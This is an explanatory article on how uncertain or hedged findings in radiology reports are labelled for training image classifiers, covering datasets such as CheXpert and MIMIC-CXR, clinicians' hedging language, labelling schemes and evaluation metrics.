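# Hedged findings in automated clinical labelling: true, false and uncertain labels and their effect on trained classifiers

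## What is an uncertain label, and where does it come from?

When a hospital takes an X-ray, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) writes a short prose report on it. To train a program to recognise disease in such images, researchers need a list of findings for each image, with every finding marked true or false. They usually get the list by running another program over the reports. But radiologists often write that a finding is "possible" or that they "cannot exclude" it, and neither mark fits. Many labelling schemes therefore add a third value, uncertain, for a finding that the radiologist has neither clearly affirmed nor clearly denied.

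Developers then have to decide how to handle the uncertain labels in training, and it is not obvious in advance that the decision matters much. Most of the evidence comes from radiology, especially chest X-rays, and may not apply to other kinds of clinical text.

### From examination to classifier

A radiologist writes one report for each examination, which often includes more than one image, such as a front view and a side view. A program called a labeller reads the report and outputs a value, or label, for each finding on a fixed list. Developers pair every image with the labels from its report and train an image classifier on the pairs. The trained classifier takes only an image and outputs a probability for each finding.

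Much of the research on uncertain labels uses one dataset, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues released in *CheXpert* (2019). It contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, from examinations at Stanford Hospital between October 2002 and July 2017, with labels for 14 observations. Twelve of these are pathologies, and the other two are "support devices" (such as tubes and pacemakers) and "no finding". The radiology reports only became public in 2024, when Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues published 187,711 of them with 223,228 images in *CheXpert Plus*. There are fewer reports than images because each report covers a whole examination. A finding visible only in the side view therefore also becomes a label on the front view. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists this mismatch among the weaknesses of such datasets.

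Radiologists can label images directly, and they do for small test sets, but labelling a large training set this way would take too long. In *Building a Benchmark Dataset and Classifiers for Sentence-Level Findings*, Syeda-Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019) had more than 40 radiologists describe chest X-rays in short template reports, a format meant to be quick, and observed a speed of 20 images an hour. At that speed, one radiologist would need about 11,200 hours for the CheXpert images, or more than five years of 40-hour weeks. Three independent readings of each image, which Irvin and colleagues collected for their small validation set, would take one radiologist sixteen years. Crowd workers label ordinary photographs cheaply, but people without medical training cannot label X-rays, which is the reason Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) gave in *ChestX-ray8* for mining reports instead.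 Automated labellers are much faster. The one that Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2021) built for brain scans in *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* processed 121,556 examinations in under 30 minutes.

Reports are still the main source of training labels for chest X-rays, according to Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*. Irvin and colleagues labelled reports with hand-written rules, but more recent studies have used language models. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark findings in reports on collarbones, elbows and thumbs as true, false or uncertain. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434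 reports on chest CT scans, allowing only true and false, so the uncertain label is optional.

### One report and its labels

Suppose a radiologist writes the following (the report is invented): "Moderate left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Possible consolidation at the left lung base." A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, a pneumothorax is air in the same space, and consolidation means that fluid or other material has filled the air spaces of the lung. If the labeller's list also includes fractures, its output looks like this:

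| Finding | What the radiologist wrote | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | "Moderate left pleural effusion" | true (1) |
| Pneumothorax | "No pneumothorax" | false (0) |
| Consolidation | "Possible consolidation" | uncertain (u) |
| Fracture | nothing | unmentioned (blank) |

The names for the label values vary between papers. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, call the four values positive, negative, uncertain and blank, and Chambon and colleagues code uncertain as −1.

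When a report doesn't mention a finding, the radiologist has not necessarily ruled it out. Usually the radiologist had no reason to mention it, but Wood and colleagues observed that neuroradiologists often leave out minor abnormalities when a scan also shows something more important.

Real reports are less tidy than the invented one. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, print an example from a Boston hospital. The radiologist describes opacities (pale patches) at the base of both lungs that could be due to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and adds that "superimposed infection cannot be excluded". The opacities are labelled true, while atelectasis and pneumonia are labelled uncertain, which seems right because the radiologist sees the patches but does not know their cause. The next sentence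 begins "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion", and pleural effusion is labelled true, although most readers would call that wording a hedge.

### Why the hedged finding is a problem

A standard classifier learns from a penalty, the loss. For each finding, the training procedure compares the classifier's probability *p* with the label *y* and computes

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

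Say the classifier gives pleural effusion a probability of 0.8. If the label is 1, the loss is 0.22. If the label is 0, it is 1.61. Training adjusts the classifier to shrink the loss, which pushes the probability up in one case and down in the other. For the possible consolidation, *y* is neither 1 nor 0, and the formula has nothing to work with. Developers have to replace the label with a number, leave it out of the loss, or redesign the classifier's output. (A blank leaves the same gap, which developers commonly fill with 0.)

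Researchers can easily choose how to label uncertain findings without drawing attention to the choice. Wang and colleagues removed uncertain mentions along with negated ones and kept only 0 and 1 as labels, so a patient with "possible pneumonia" and a patient with "no pneumonia" could both enter training as a 0.

How much uncertain labels could matter depends on the finding, as the CheXpert counts show. The two middle columns of the table, taken from Irvin and colleagues, give shares of all examinations in the training set. The last column, calculated from the image counts in Chambon and colleagues, excludes images whose report does not mention the finding.

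| Finding | True | Uncertain | Uncertain, as a share of images with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.44% | 8.34% | 68% |
| Atelectasis | 15.63% | 15.66% | 49% |
| Consolidation | 6.78% | 12.78% | 39% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 12.26% | 3.52% | 18% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 26.06% | 6.17% | 15% |
| Pleural effusion | 40.34% | 5.02% | 9% |
| Fracture | 3.87% | 0.26% | 5% |

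For consolidation and pneumonia, uncertain labels outnumber true ones. Changing every uncertain label to true would raise the number of positive examinations from 12,730 to 36,706 for consolidation, and from 4,576 to 20,234 for pneumonia, more than a fourfold increase. A classifier trained on the changed pneumonia labels would learn to recognise pneumonia mostly from cases in which the radiologist did not commit to that diagnosis. For fracture, the same step would add only 484 examinations to 7,270, which seems unlikely to change much.

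These proportions depend on Stanford's reports as much as on the diseases. In the Boston data of Johnson and colleagues, only 1.3% of examinations have an uncertain label for consolidation, against 4.6% with a true one. They ran two labellers and counted disagreements separately, but counting every disagreement as uncertain would raise the share only to about 2%. The pneumonia labels are more like Stanford's, with 7.8% uncertain and 6.9% true. The Boston patients all came through the emergency department, and the labellers there used other parts of the report when it had no summary section, so the contrast may not be due to how the radiologists write.

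### Whose uncertainty?

Researchers use the word "uncertainty" whether the clinician, the labeller or the image classifier is uncertain, so the three are easy to confuse.

An uncertain label can reflect a clinician's doubt about the patient or ambiguity in the report's text. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) distinguishes explicit uncertainty, which radiologists express in phrases such as "probably" or "possible", from implicit uncertainty, which arises because reports leave things out. Of these two, an uncertain label can capture only explicit uncertainty. Text ambiguity occurs when, for example, a radiologist writes "heart size is stable". The radiologist may know whether the heart is enlarged, but a reader without the earlier report cannot tell. The labeller of Irvin and colleagues gives this ambiguity the same uncertain value as diagnostic doubt.

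A labeller's doubt is about the text. A good labeller should be confident in labelling "possible consolidation" as uncertain. A garbled sentence might leave the same labeller unsure whether to choose true or false, even though the radiologist had no doubt. The system in *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) uses the labeller's doubt to decide which reports need an expert. It labels a report automatically when its confidence is high enough and passes the rest to experts, and it handled 55–90% of reports without them. In practice, the radiologist's doubt and the labeller's overlap somewhat, since the observations that the radiologist had marked as uncertain were also the hardest for the system's labellers to learn.

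An image classifier's uncertainty is about the image, and it appears as a probability near the middle of the range, such as 0.5. A poor image or too few training examples can cause it even when the report contains no hedge. A report can also contain a hedge when the finding is clearly visible. The pale patches in the Boston report were easy to see, and the hedge was about their cause.

Fytas and colleagues compared uncertainty in radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with uncertainty in the matching reports. Two radiologists labelled 650 X-rays from the image alone, with a senior colleague settling their disagreements, and separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. Across 12 pathologies, the image labels contained 248 uncertain values and the report labels 80. Part of the gap probably arose because the radiologists who wrote the original reports knew the patient's history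 and the image readers did not. Even so, the uncertain labels in a dataset do not reliably identify its difficult images.

### How researchers measure success

The labeller and the classifier each need testing against a reference standard, the judgement that the testers treat as the truth. This is usually a radiologist's reading of the same reports for a labeller, and may be a reading of either the reports or the images for a classifier.

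Labellers are usually measured by precision, recall and F1. Suppose 16 reports in a test set hedge about pneumonia, and a labeller marks 10 reports as uncertain for pneumonia, 8 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, is 8/10 = 0.80. Its recall, the share of actual cases that it flags, is 8/16 = 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 0.62. When precision and recall are far apart, the harmonic mean is much closer to the lower value than an ordinary average is. A labeller with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18.

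Fytas and colleagues point out that F1 can change merely because a finding becomes rarer. If 500 of 1,000 patients have the finding, a classifier that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others has an F1 of 0.84. If only 50 have it, the same classifier scores 0.43, because its 95 false alarms outnumber the 40 cases it correctly flags. Since rules for uncertain labels change how many cases count as positive, F1 scores from test sets built under different rules are not comparable.

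AUC, the most common measure for image classifiers, avoids this. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with a fracture get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient with a fracture and one without. The patient with the fracture scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

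In *Did You Get What You Paid For?*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022) tested how labelling errors affect a trained classifier. They took 121,356 chest X-rays that radiologists had labelled by hand and corrupted the labels until they resembled the output of a labeller with an F1 of 0.80. Classifiers trained on all the corrupted labels reached an AUC of 0.929, against 0.937 with the radiologists' own labels. With about 12,000 images the gap was far wider, 0.732 against 0.904. A large dataset can therefore make up for a good deal of labelling error. But Kim and colleagues introduced their errors at random and acknowledge that a real labeller's mistakes would be more complicated. If a developer turns every "possible consolidation" into a 1, any resulting errors are false positives, and more data labelled the same way would not cancel them out.

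Calibration is agreement between the predicted probabilities and how often the finding is present. If a classifier gives 100 patients a probability of 0.7 for edema, about 70 of them should have it. If only 40 do, the classifier is overconfident. Irvin and colleagues assessed calibration with a scaled form of the Brier score, which starts from the squared difference between probability and outcome. A prediction of 0.7 contributes 0.09 if the finding is present and 0.49 if it is absent. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if every probability is halved. Calibration matters particularly for uncertain labels because counting them all as true can greatly increase the share of positive training examples. For consolidation, the share nearly triples, from 6.78% to 19.56%, and a classifier trained that way may well give every patient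 a higher probability while ranking them exactly as before.

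## Why do clinicians hedge, and what do their phrases mean?

A radiologist may write "possible pneumonia" because the image is blurred, because the pale patch could be something else, or because a missed pneumonia could lead to a lawsuit. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, uses "hedging" only for evasive statements, not for honest expressions of doubt. The difference matters to the doctor who has to act on the report, but a labeller processes only the wording, so it gives both the same value.

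### Reasons for hedging

Clinicians sometimes hedge because the image isn't clear enough to show whether a finding is present. To look for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, radiologists use a CT scan timed to when an injected contrast agent reaches those arteries. If the timing is off or the patient breathes, a clot can be impossible to see. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (2026) gives the example "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level". This means the radiologist found no clot in the larger branches, but there could be one further out.

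Radiologists also hedge when two diagnoses look alike. Atelectasis and consolidation both appear as pale patches on a chest X-ray, so a radiologist may write "atelectasis versus consolidation" and leave the choice to the doctor who examines the patient. "Versus" was among the six most frequent hedging terms in the large count reported in *Between Always and Never* (Callen, Dupont and colleagues, 2020). A radiologist who uses it may be almost sure that one of the two conditions is present, but separate uncertain labels for atelectasis and consolidation do not record that.

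In early or borderline disease, the radiologist sees some of the expected signs but not all. The best data on this come from Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, who sorted 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital into negative, indeterminate and positive. The median appendix measured 6 mm in the negative group, 8 mm in the indeterminate group and 12 mm in the positive group. Radiologists described a thickened wall in 0.4%, 47% and 65% of cases respectively. In one borderline case, with a 7 mm appendix, the radiologist wrote "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded". The same radiologist described the wall and drew the conclusion, which weakens the evidence, but the results fit the idea that radiologists hedge when the anatomy is borderline.

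There is weaker evidence that radiologists hedge because they lack clinical information. A radiologist who knows little about the patient may add "correlate with clinical context", and McCoubrie argues that a good clinical history allows radiologists to hedge less. He cites a systematic review in which better histories improved the accuracy and confidence of reports. In the Bangkok data, 33% of indeterminate reports contained a request for clinical correlation, against 6% of negative and 1% of positive ones. This shows that radiologists ask for more information when they are unsure, but not that missing information made them unsure.

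The direct evidence that clinicians hedge for fear of blame comes from their own accounts. In the interview study *Sonographers’ perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation*, all the participants (specialists who perform ultrasound scans) said that fear of litigation affected their work, and many felt compelled to write ambiguously. One said, "If medical legal wasn't an issue, I would be more decisive". Such interviews show that the motive exists, but not how many hedges it explains. According to McCoubrie, defensive hedging does not protect radiologists from liability.

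The radiologist Jenny Hoang suggests two more reasons for hedging, inexperience and a belief that imaging is never definitive, in an opinion piece that Radiology Business summarised in *What happens when radiologists hedge even when certain*. Both reasons are conjecture. Callen and colleagues found no significant correlation between radiologists' years of practice and their rate of hedging, although only 20 radiologists had read enough scans to be included in that comparison.

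### How often radiologists hedge

Callen and colleagues collected all 642,569 diagnostic reports that 171 radiologists signed at one academic centre in San Francisco between 2011 and 2015, excluding breast imaging and procedures. Their program searched each report's impression, or summary section, for a fixed list of hedging words and phrases, and found at least one in 33.8% of reports. "Likely" and "could" were among the most common.

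The rate of hedging varied between departments. Chest specialists hedged in 55% of their reports, abdominal specialists in 54%, musculoskeletal specialists in 35%, brain specialists in 34%, and the general service in 29.5%. The 55% figure does not apply to chest X-rays, because the general service read the plain X-rays at this centre.

Reports on inpatients contained a hedge more often (40%) than those on emergency patients (35%) or outpatients (28%). Callen and colleagues suggest this is because inpatients are sicker or their doctors send vaguer requests. But being an inpatient no longer made a significant difference once they accounted for the department and the length of the impression, so those two factors may explain most of the gap.

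Individual radiologists ranged from 20% to 55%, and the spread persisted within departments. A dataset's uncertain labels therefore depend partly on which radiologists read the scans.

To check the program, two radiologists read samples of the reports without seeing the word list. Their only instruction was to decide whether the writer was expressing uncertainty or hedging. One said yes for 43% of reports and the other for 31%. They agreed on 84% of the 452 reports that both read, with a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's F1 was 0.90 against the first reader and 0.77 against the second. Radiologists evidently have different thresholds for calling something a hedge.

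Hedge counts also depend on which phrases are on the word list. The San Francisco list includes "no definite" and "no gross", so "no definite pneumothorax" counts as uncertain. *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?* even counts "no evidence of", which most readers would take as a plain denial. *Research quantifies incidence of ‘hedge’ statements in radiology reports* (Hayes, 2009) describes an earlier count at Stanford, in which 30.9% of 900,600 reports contained hedges. That is close to the San Francisco figure, but the two counts used different programs, so the match could be partly luck.

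All these are shares of reports with a hedge anywhere in the text counted. A radiologist who firmly denies ten findings and hedges on an eleventh still adds one to the total. For a single finding, the rate is usually lower:

| Finding and source of reports | Reports | Share uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis, CT, Bangkok | 983 | 15.5% |
| Pulmonary embolism, CT, UMass Memorial Health | 173 | 20% |
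| Pulmonary embolism, CT, Baystate Medical Center | 420 | 15% |
| Edema, chest X-ray, Boston | 63,482 | 19% |

The edema figure comes from *Modeling disagreement in automatic data labeling for semi-supervised learning* and covers only reports that mention edema and on which two labellers agreed. The other figures come from people reading the reports. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues excluded scans in which the radiologist could not find the appendix, and the UMass figure excludes scans too poor to interpret, so both rates omit some of the most doubtful cases. A rate of 15–20% is not universal, since hedges are rare in the German limb reports that Kreutzer and colleagues labelled.

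### What the phrases mean

Several research groups have asked clinicians how much certainty a phrase expresses. Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, gave ten terms to 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians (the doctors who request scans) at a cancer centre in São Paulo. Each person rated the terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). The table gives the average rating for six of the terms, with the lowest and highest ratings in brackets.

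| Term | Radiologists | Referring physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 9.2 (1–10) | 9.2 (6–10) |
| Suspicious | 8.2 (6–10) | 7.4 (5–9) |
| Probably | 7.8 (3–10) | 8.0 (6–9) |
| Possible | 6.9 (2–9) | 7.8 (5–9) |
| Indeterminate | 4.5 (1–10) | 4.9 (1–9) |
| Unlikely | 2.7 (1–8) | 2.9 (1–9) |

The averages of the two groups are close, but individual answers varied widely. Overall agreement on the ranking was poor, with kappa values between 0.10 and 0.35. Some of the extreme answers may come from people who read the scale backwards, as it is hard to see why else a radiologist would give "compatible" a 1. Even on average, the referring physicians rated "possible" and "probably" almost the same. The numbers are positions on a scale, so a 7 does not mean a probability of 70%.

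Other surveys had clinicians assign probabilities to phrases. In *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists*, Gunn, Tuttle and colleagues (2016) asked both groups how likely it was that a patient had metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), given each of ten phrases in a hypothetical report. Many in both groups chose the lowest band, 0–25%, for "cannot exclude" and "may represent". Radiologists gave "suspicious for", "consistent with" and "compatible with" higher probabilities than primary care physicians did. A radiologist who writes "consistent with metastatic disease" may therefore intend a firmer diagnosis than the patient's doctor understands.

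Studies differ on how serious this gap between writers and readers is. In *Radiology Reports*, Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013) found that most radiologists and most non-radiologists chose the same percentage range for 26 of 36 items. The exceptions included "probable", "suggestive of" and even "normal". In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021) found less of a problem. Their radiologists and emergency physicians differed significantly on only one of 18 phrases, "compatible with", which radiologists again took to be stronger. But with 32 radiologists and 42 emergency physicians, the survey could easily have missed moderate differences. It also found no phrase that specifically marked a probability of around 50% or below, where a labeller would most need one.

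Writers disagree considerably with one another, and this matters more for labelling than the gap between writers and readers. At one academic hospital, 142 radiologists picked a phrase for each of six levels of certainty. For an intermediate likelihood, 51% chose "may represent", a phrase that many of Gunn's respondents put at the bottom of the scale. For a high likelihood, the most popular choice was "most likely", which only 31% picked. Overall agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

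Chapman, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested whether context changes how radiologists interpret these phrases by showing them the cue words both alone and in context. Overall, context did not significantly change the probabilities the radiologists assigned, although it had more effect on words that affirm a finding than on words that deny one.

### Standard vocabularies

If the trouble is that each radiologist has a private vocabulary, an obvious remedy is a shared one. Panicek and Hricak (2016), in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a short list of terms that they developed in 2009 at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The list itself appears in every report there, so readers can look up what a term means. A presentation from the American College of Radiology, or ACR, gives the five steps:

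| Term | Estimated certainty |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | more than 90% |
| Suspicious for, probable | about 75% |
| Possible | about 50% |
| Less likely | about 25% |
| Unlikely | less than 10% |

Panicek and Hricak's scale does not include "cannot exclude". They designed it to help doctors and patients understand the report. Researchers have since mapped hedging phrases to probabilities for use with classifiers, as in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*.

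In São Paulo, 86% of referring physicians and 68% of radiologists fully supported a standard list of phrases. In a qualitative study by Westafer, Walsh and colleagues, many physicians favoured standardised wording, but most resisted percentages in reports on pulmonary embolism. Many worried that a number would leave them without a clear course of action. That seems a fair complaint, because an emergency doctor who reads that there is a 50% chance of a clot still does not know whether to start a blood thinner.

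Radiologists have been slow to adopt standard lexicons. Silva and colleagues report that Memorial Sloan Kettering introduced its list gradually over five years and eventually won broad acceptance. An academic health system let its abdominal radiologists decide whether to add a certainty scale to their reports. Among reports that contained a certainty phrase, 3.6% included the scale after one month and 40% after two years, though use varied greatly between radiologists. McCoubrie wrote in October 2026 that standard lexicons were still not in widespread use.

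A deeper objection is that a fixed vocabulary changes clinicians' words without changing their judgement. Suppose two radiologists look at the same X-ray, and one puts the chance of pneumonia at 25% and the other at 75%. Once both have learned the scale, one will write "less likely" and the other "probable". The scale makes their disagreement easier to see, but it doesn't make either of them more accurate.

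Studies of teaching can blur the difference between sounding confident and having good reason to be. Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, trained radiologists in Karachi to use certainty phrases more deliberately. They counted 82 such phrases in 40 reports before the training, 47 in 50 reports after a first session and 57 in 50 after a second. Phrases of intermediate certainty, such as "possible", fell from 52 to 26 and then 28. The radiologists sounded surer, but Zafar and colleagues did not check the reports against the patients' final diagnoses, so we don't know whether the new confidence was justified. The mix of diseases also changed between samples.

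Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues did have final diagnoses, and they tested a stricter kind of standardisation. They applied fixed rules to the features in each report, such as the width of the appendix and inflammation of the surrounding fat, to assign one of four grades: negative, possible, probable or positive. With a 6 mm cut-off for the width, 46% of cases were graded possible or probable. A 7 mm cut-off reduced this to 28%, still well above the 15.5% that radiologists had left indeterminate in their own words. The rule-based grades also generally agreed less with the final diagnosis than the radiologists' wording did. The radiologists had presumably weighed details that the rules ignored.

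Better wording may still recover a judgement that the radiologist made but expressed badly. Two other radiologists reread the 152 indeterminate reports, without the images, and tried to infer what the writer had meant. They reclassified 33 as negative and none as positive. Among patients without appendicitis, the share with a clearly negative report rose from 80.5% to 85.9%, but the negative group also gained one patient with appendicitis. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested whether radiologists would make the same gain by adopting standard terms themselves.

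### Probably present, probably absent

An uncertain label can therefore cover very different beliefs. On Panicek and Hricak's scale, "suspicious for" means about 75% and "less likely" about 25%, yet a labeller with one middle value may give both the same label. Developers sometimes merge likely and unlikely findings deliberately. In *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, radiologists first separated "probable positive" from "probable negative", but the developers then combined them into a single "probable" class because the categories were so unequal in size. This put a report of a filling defect that "may represent an embolus" in the same class as a report of no clot on a slightly limited scan.

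In *CLEAR*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had an expert re-annotate some of the Boston chest X-ray reports and found the existing values too coarse for the degrees of certainty that radiologists express. They expanded the set to five values: confidently present, likely present, neutral, likely absent and confidently absent.

In the Bangkok data, 0.8% of patients with negative reports turned out to have appendicitis, compared with 35.5% of those with indeterminate reports and 95.2% of those with positive ones. The indeterminate group fell between the other two on average, but it combined patients with different rates of appendicitis. Of the 33 patients whose reports the second readers moved to negative, only one had appendicitis. Among the other 119, 53 had it, or 45%.

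Appendicitis rates differed even more between the rule-based grades. With the 6 mm cut-off, 12.5% of "possible" cases and 70% of "probable" cases were appendicitis. Because the "possible" group was much larger, merging the two would give an uncertain group with a rate of 21%, which describes neither well.

Of the 152 patients whose original CT reports were indeterminate, 54 had appendicitis and 98 did not. Changing every uncertain label to true would therefore mislabel 98 patients, while changing them all to false would mislabel 54. These scans cover one disease at one hospital, and the proportions for pneumonia on a chest X-ray could be quite different, though the calculation would be similar.

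## What should count as uncertain in a labelling scheme?

Someone has to decide which reports get an uncertain label before developers can change those labels to true or false. Labelling schemes differ in what they count as uncertain. For example, "possible edema" and "heart size is stable" get the same label in one scheme and different labels in another. A finding that the radiologist never mentions may be labelled as false, given a separate label or, on a literal reading of one definition, labelled as unclear.

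### Existing schemes

The uncertain label is older than the chest X-ray datasets. *A controlled trial of automated classification of negation from clinical notes* (2005) describes a program that marked each medical concept in 41 outpatient records from Johns Hopkins as a positive, negative or uncertain assertion.

The 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a competition for programs that interpret hospital records, used more classes than true, false and uncertain. According to *Knowledge-rich temporal relation identification and classification in clinical notes*, the organisers supplied 426 discharge summaries and gave every medical problem in them one of six "assertion" classes. These included "possible", conditional (breathlessness that comes on with exertion), hypothetical (a fever that should bring the patient back to hospital) and not associated with the patient. The Chinese records in *Developing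 a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* include a patient whose brother has diabetes, and a three-label scheme has no suitable label for the brother's illness. In that corpus, a preliminary diagnosis of diabetes counts as "possible" even when the doctor uses no hedging word.

Recording such cases separately is one way to keep them out of the uncertain class. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* dropped the class for other people's illnesses from its scheme for French text and linked each problem to the person who has it.

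Schemes for radiology have fewer classes. For RadGraph (2021), Jain and colleagues had radiologists mark each observation in a report as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. MIMIC-CXR-JPG, the Boston dataset, has the same values as CheXpert. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024) introduces MAPLEZ, a labeller that asks a language model about one finding at a time. For CLEAR, Jiang and colleagues' method for evaluating reports, human annotators chose from five values.

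| Scheme | What gets a label | Values | If the text doesn't mention the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2/VA (2010) | each mention of a medical problem | present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, not associated with the patient | no label |
| RadGraph (2021) | each mention of an observation | definitely present, uncertain, definitely absent | no label |
| CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR-JPG (2019) | 14 findings, once per report | true, uncertain, false | blank |
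| MAPLEZ (2024) | 13 findings, once per report | present, uncertain, stable, absent | "not mentioned" |
| CLEAR (2025) | 13 findings, once per report | confidently present, likely present, neutral, likely absent, confidently absent | one of the five values, with a flag |

### Is an unmentioned finding false?

The question of how to label a finding that the report doesn't mention arises only in schemes with a fixed list of findings. The simplest answer is to treat the label as missing and train only on findings that the radiologist affirmed or denied, but this leaves few negative examples of some findings, because radiologists deny some routinely and others almost never. In the Boston data, Johnson and colleagues counted 42,335 examinations with an explicit denial of pneumothorax but only 937 with a denial of atelectasis, compared with 45,088 in which the radiologist affirmed atelectasis.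 A classifier trained only on the explicit atelectasis labels would therefore have about 48 positive examples for every negative one.

In practice, developers need to count most blanks as negatives. Irvin and colleagues define blank as a separate value, but their published counts of positive, uncertain and negative examinations add up to the full 187,641 for each finding, so the negatives must include the blanks.

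There is also a good linguistic argument for doing this. Radiologists told Jiang and colleagues that the unmentioned category overlaps with the negative one, because a phrase such as "lungs are clear" rules out many lung abnormalities without naming any. One Boston report reads, in full, "Hyperinflation. No evidence of acute disease." The CheXpert labeller gives it no label. The report names none of the findings on the list, and hyperinflation (too much air in the lungs) is an abnormality, so the labeller does not mark "no finding" either. In the dataset's documentation, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (2019) count 2,414 examinations without a CheXpert label. False would be a fair reading of the hyperinflation report for a finding such as pneumonia, but a guess for an old rib fracture.

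Jiang and colleagues therefore had annotators choose one of the five values for every finding, based on the whole report, and separately flag whether the report mentioned the finding explicitly. The flag is not part of the final label, but it helps the data managers tell a labelling error from a real difference in interpretation.

An uncertain label works only if everyone knows how to label findings that a report doesn't mention. Jiang and colleagues instructed language models to use "unclear" when the report does not indicate a clear presence or absence. Read literally, that covers every fracture the radiologist had no reason to discuss. When they added five worked examples to the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B's average F1 for negative labels across the 13 findings rose from 0.63 to 0.74. They attribute such gains to the models picking up expert conventions that they had not learned in their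 original training.

### Doubt, unreadable images and "stable"

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR-JPG use one uncertain value for at least three situations. A radiologist might write that a pattern "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema", that "the cardiac size cannot be evaluated" or that "the cardiac contours are stable".

These phrases should change a reader's estimate by different amounts. "May represent edema" is weak evidence for edema. A radiologist who can't evaluate the heart is sure that the image shows too little to judge by, so a reader should think an enlarged heart about as likely as before. With "stable", the answer depends on the previous report, so a labeller that could look up that report would often not need an uncertain value.

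Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues separated two kinds of case that have the same code in CheXpert. Their labeller, MAPLEZ, outputs "uncertain" when the radiologist expresses doubt, and "stable" when the radiologist compares a finding with an earlier report without indicating whether it is present. ("Stable cardiomegaly" would count as present, since it names the abnormality.) They separated the two so that they could handle them differently, which CheXpert's shared code prevents. When they scored labellers, they counted "uncertain" as present and "stable" as absent. They don't specify where "cannot be evaluated" belongs, though it presumably falls under "uncertain".

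CLEAR defines uncertainty differently. Its "likely present" label covers reports that suggest a finding in uncertain or ambiguous language, such as "likely reflecting compressive atelectasis". "Neutral" is for reports that lean neither way, such as the heart that cannot be evaluated and the stable cardiac contours. Jiang and colleagues then merge the five values into three for later use. "Likely present" becomes positive, "likely absent" becomes negative, and "neutral" becomes "unclear".

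After the merge, CLEAR and CheXpert both have three values, but their middle values mean different things. A report that edema "may" be present is uncertain in CheXpert but would be positive in CLEAR, where the middle value mainly covers unreadable images and ambiguous text. Counts of uncertain labels from the two schemes are therefore not comparable, even for the same reports.

Irvin's group used a similar division when people rather than a program did the labelling. The three radiologists who labelled the CheXpert validation images chose between present, "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" and absent. Because they had no neutral option, every uncertain label leaned towards present or absent, and the group could convert it to true or false.

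### Are borderline findings uncertain?

A radiologist who writes "minimal cardiac enlargement" is describing the size of the heart and may have no doubt about it. But the boundary between a normal and an enlarged heart is a convention. One common measure is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. *Discordance Analysis* (Newsome, Trivedi and Gichoya, 2025), which compared measured heart sizes with labels taken from reports, set the boundary at 0.55, but 0.50 is also in use. A heart with a ratio of 0.53 is normal by the first standard and enlarged by the second, however carefully the radiologist measures it.

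The published examples label hearts that are almost enlarged as negative or likely negative. In the Boston dataset, "cardiac size is top normal" gets a false label for cardiomegaly, and CLEAR uses "heart size is normal though increased" as its example of "likely absent". A minimally enlarged heart is outside the normal range, which is a reason to label it a mild positive. MAPLEZ can store it that way because it records severity (mild, moderate or severe) separately from presence.

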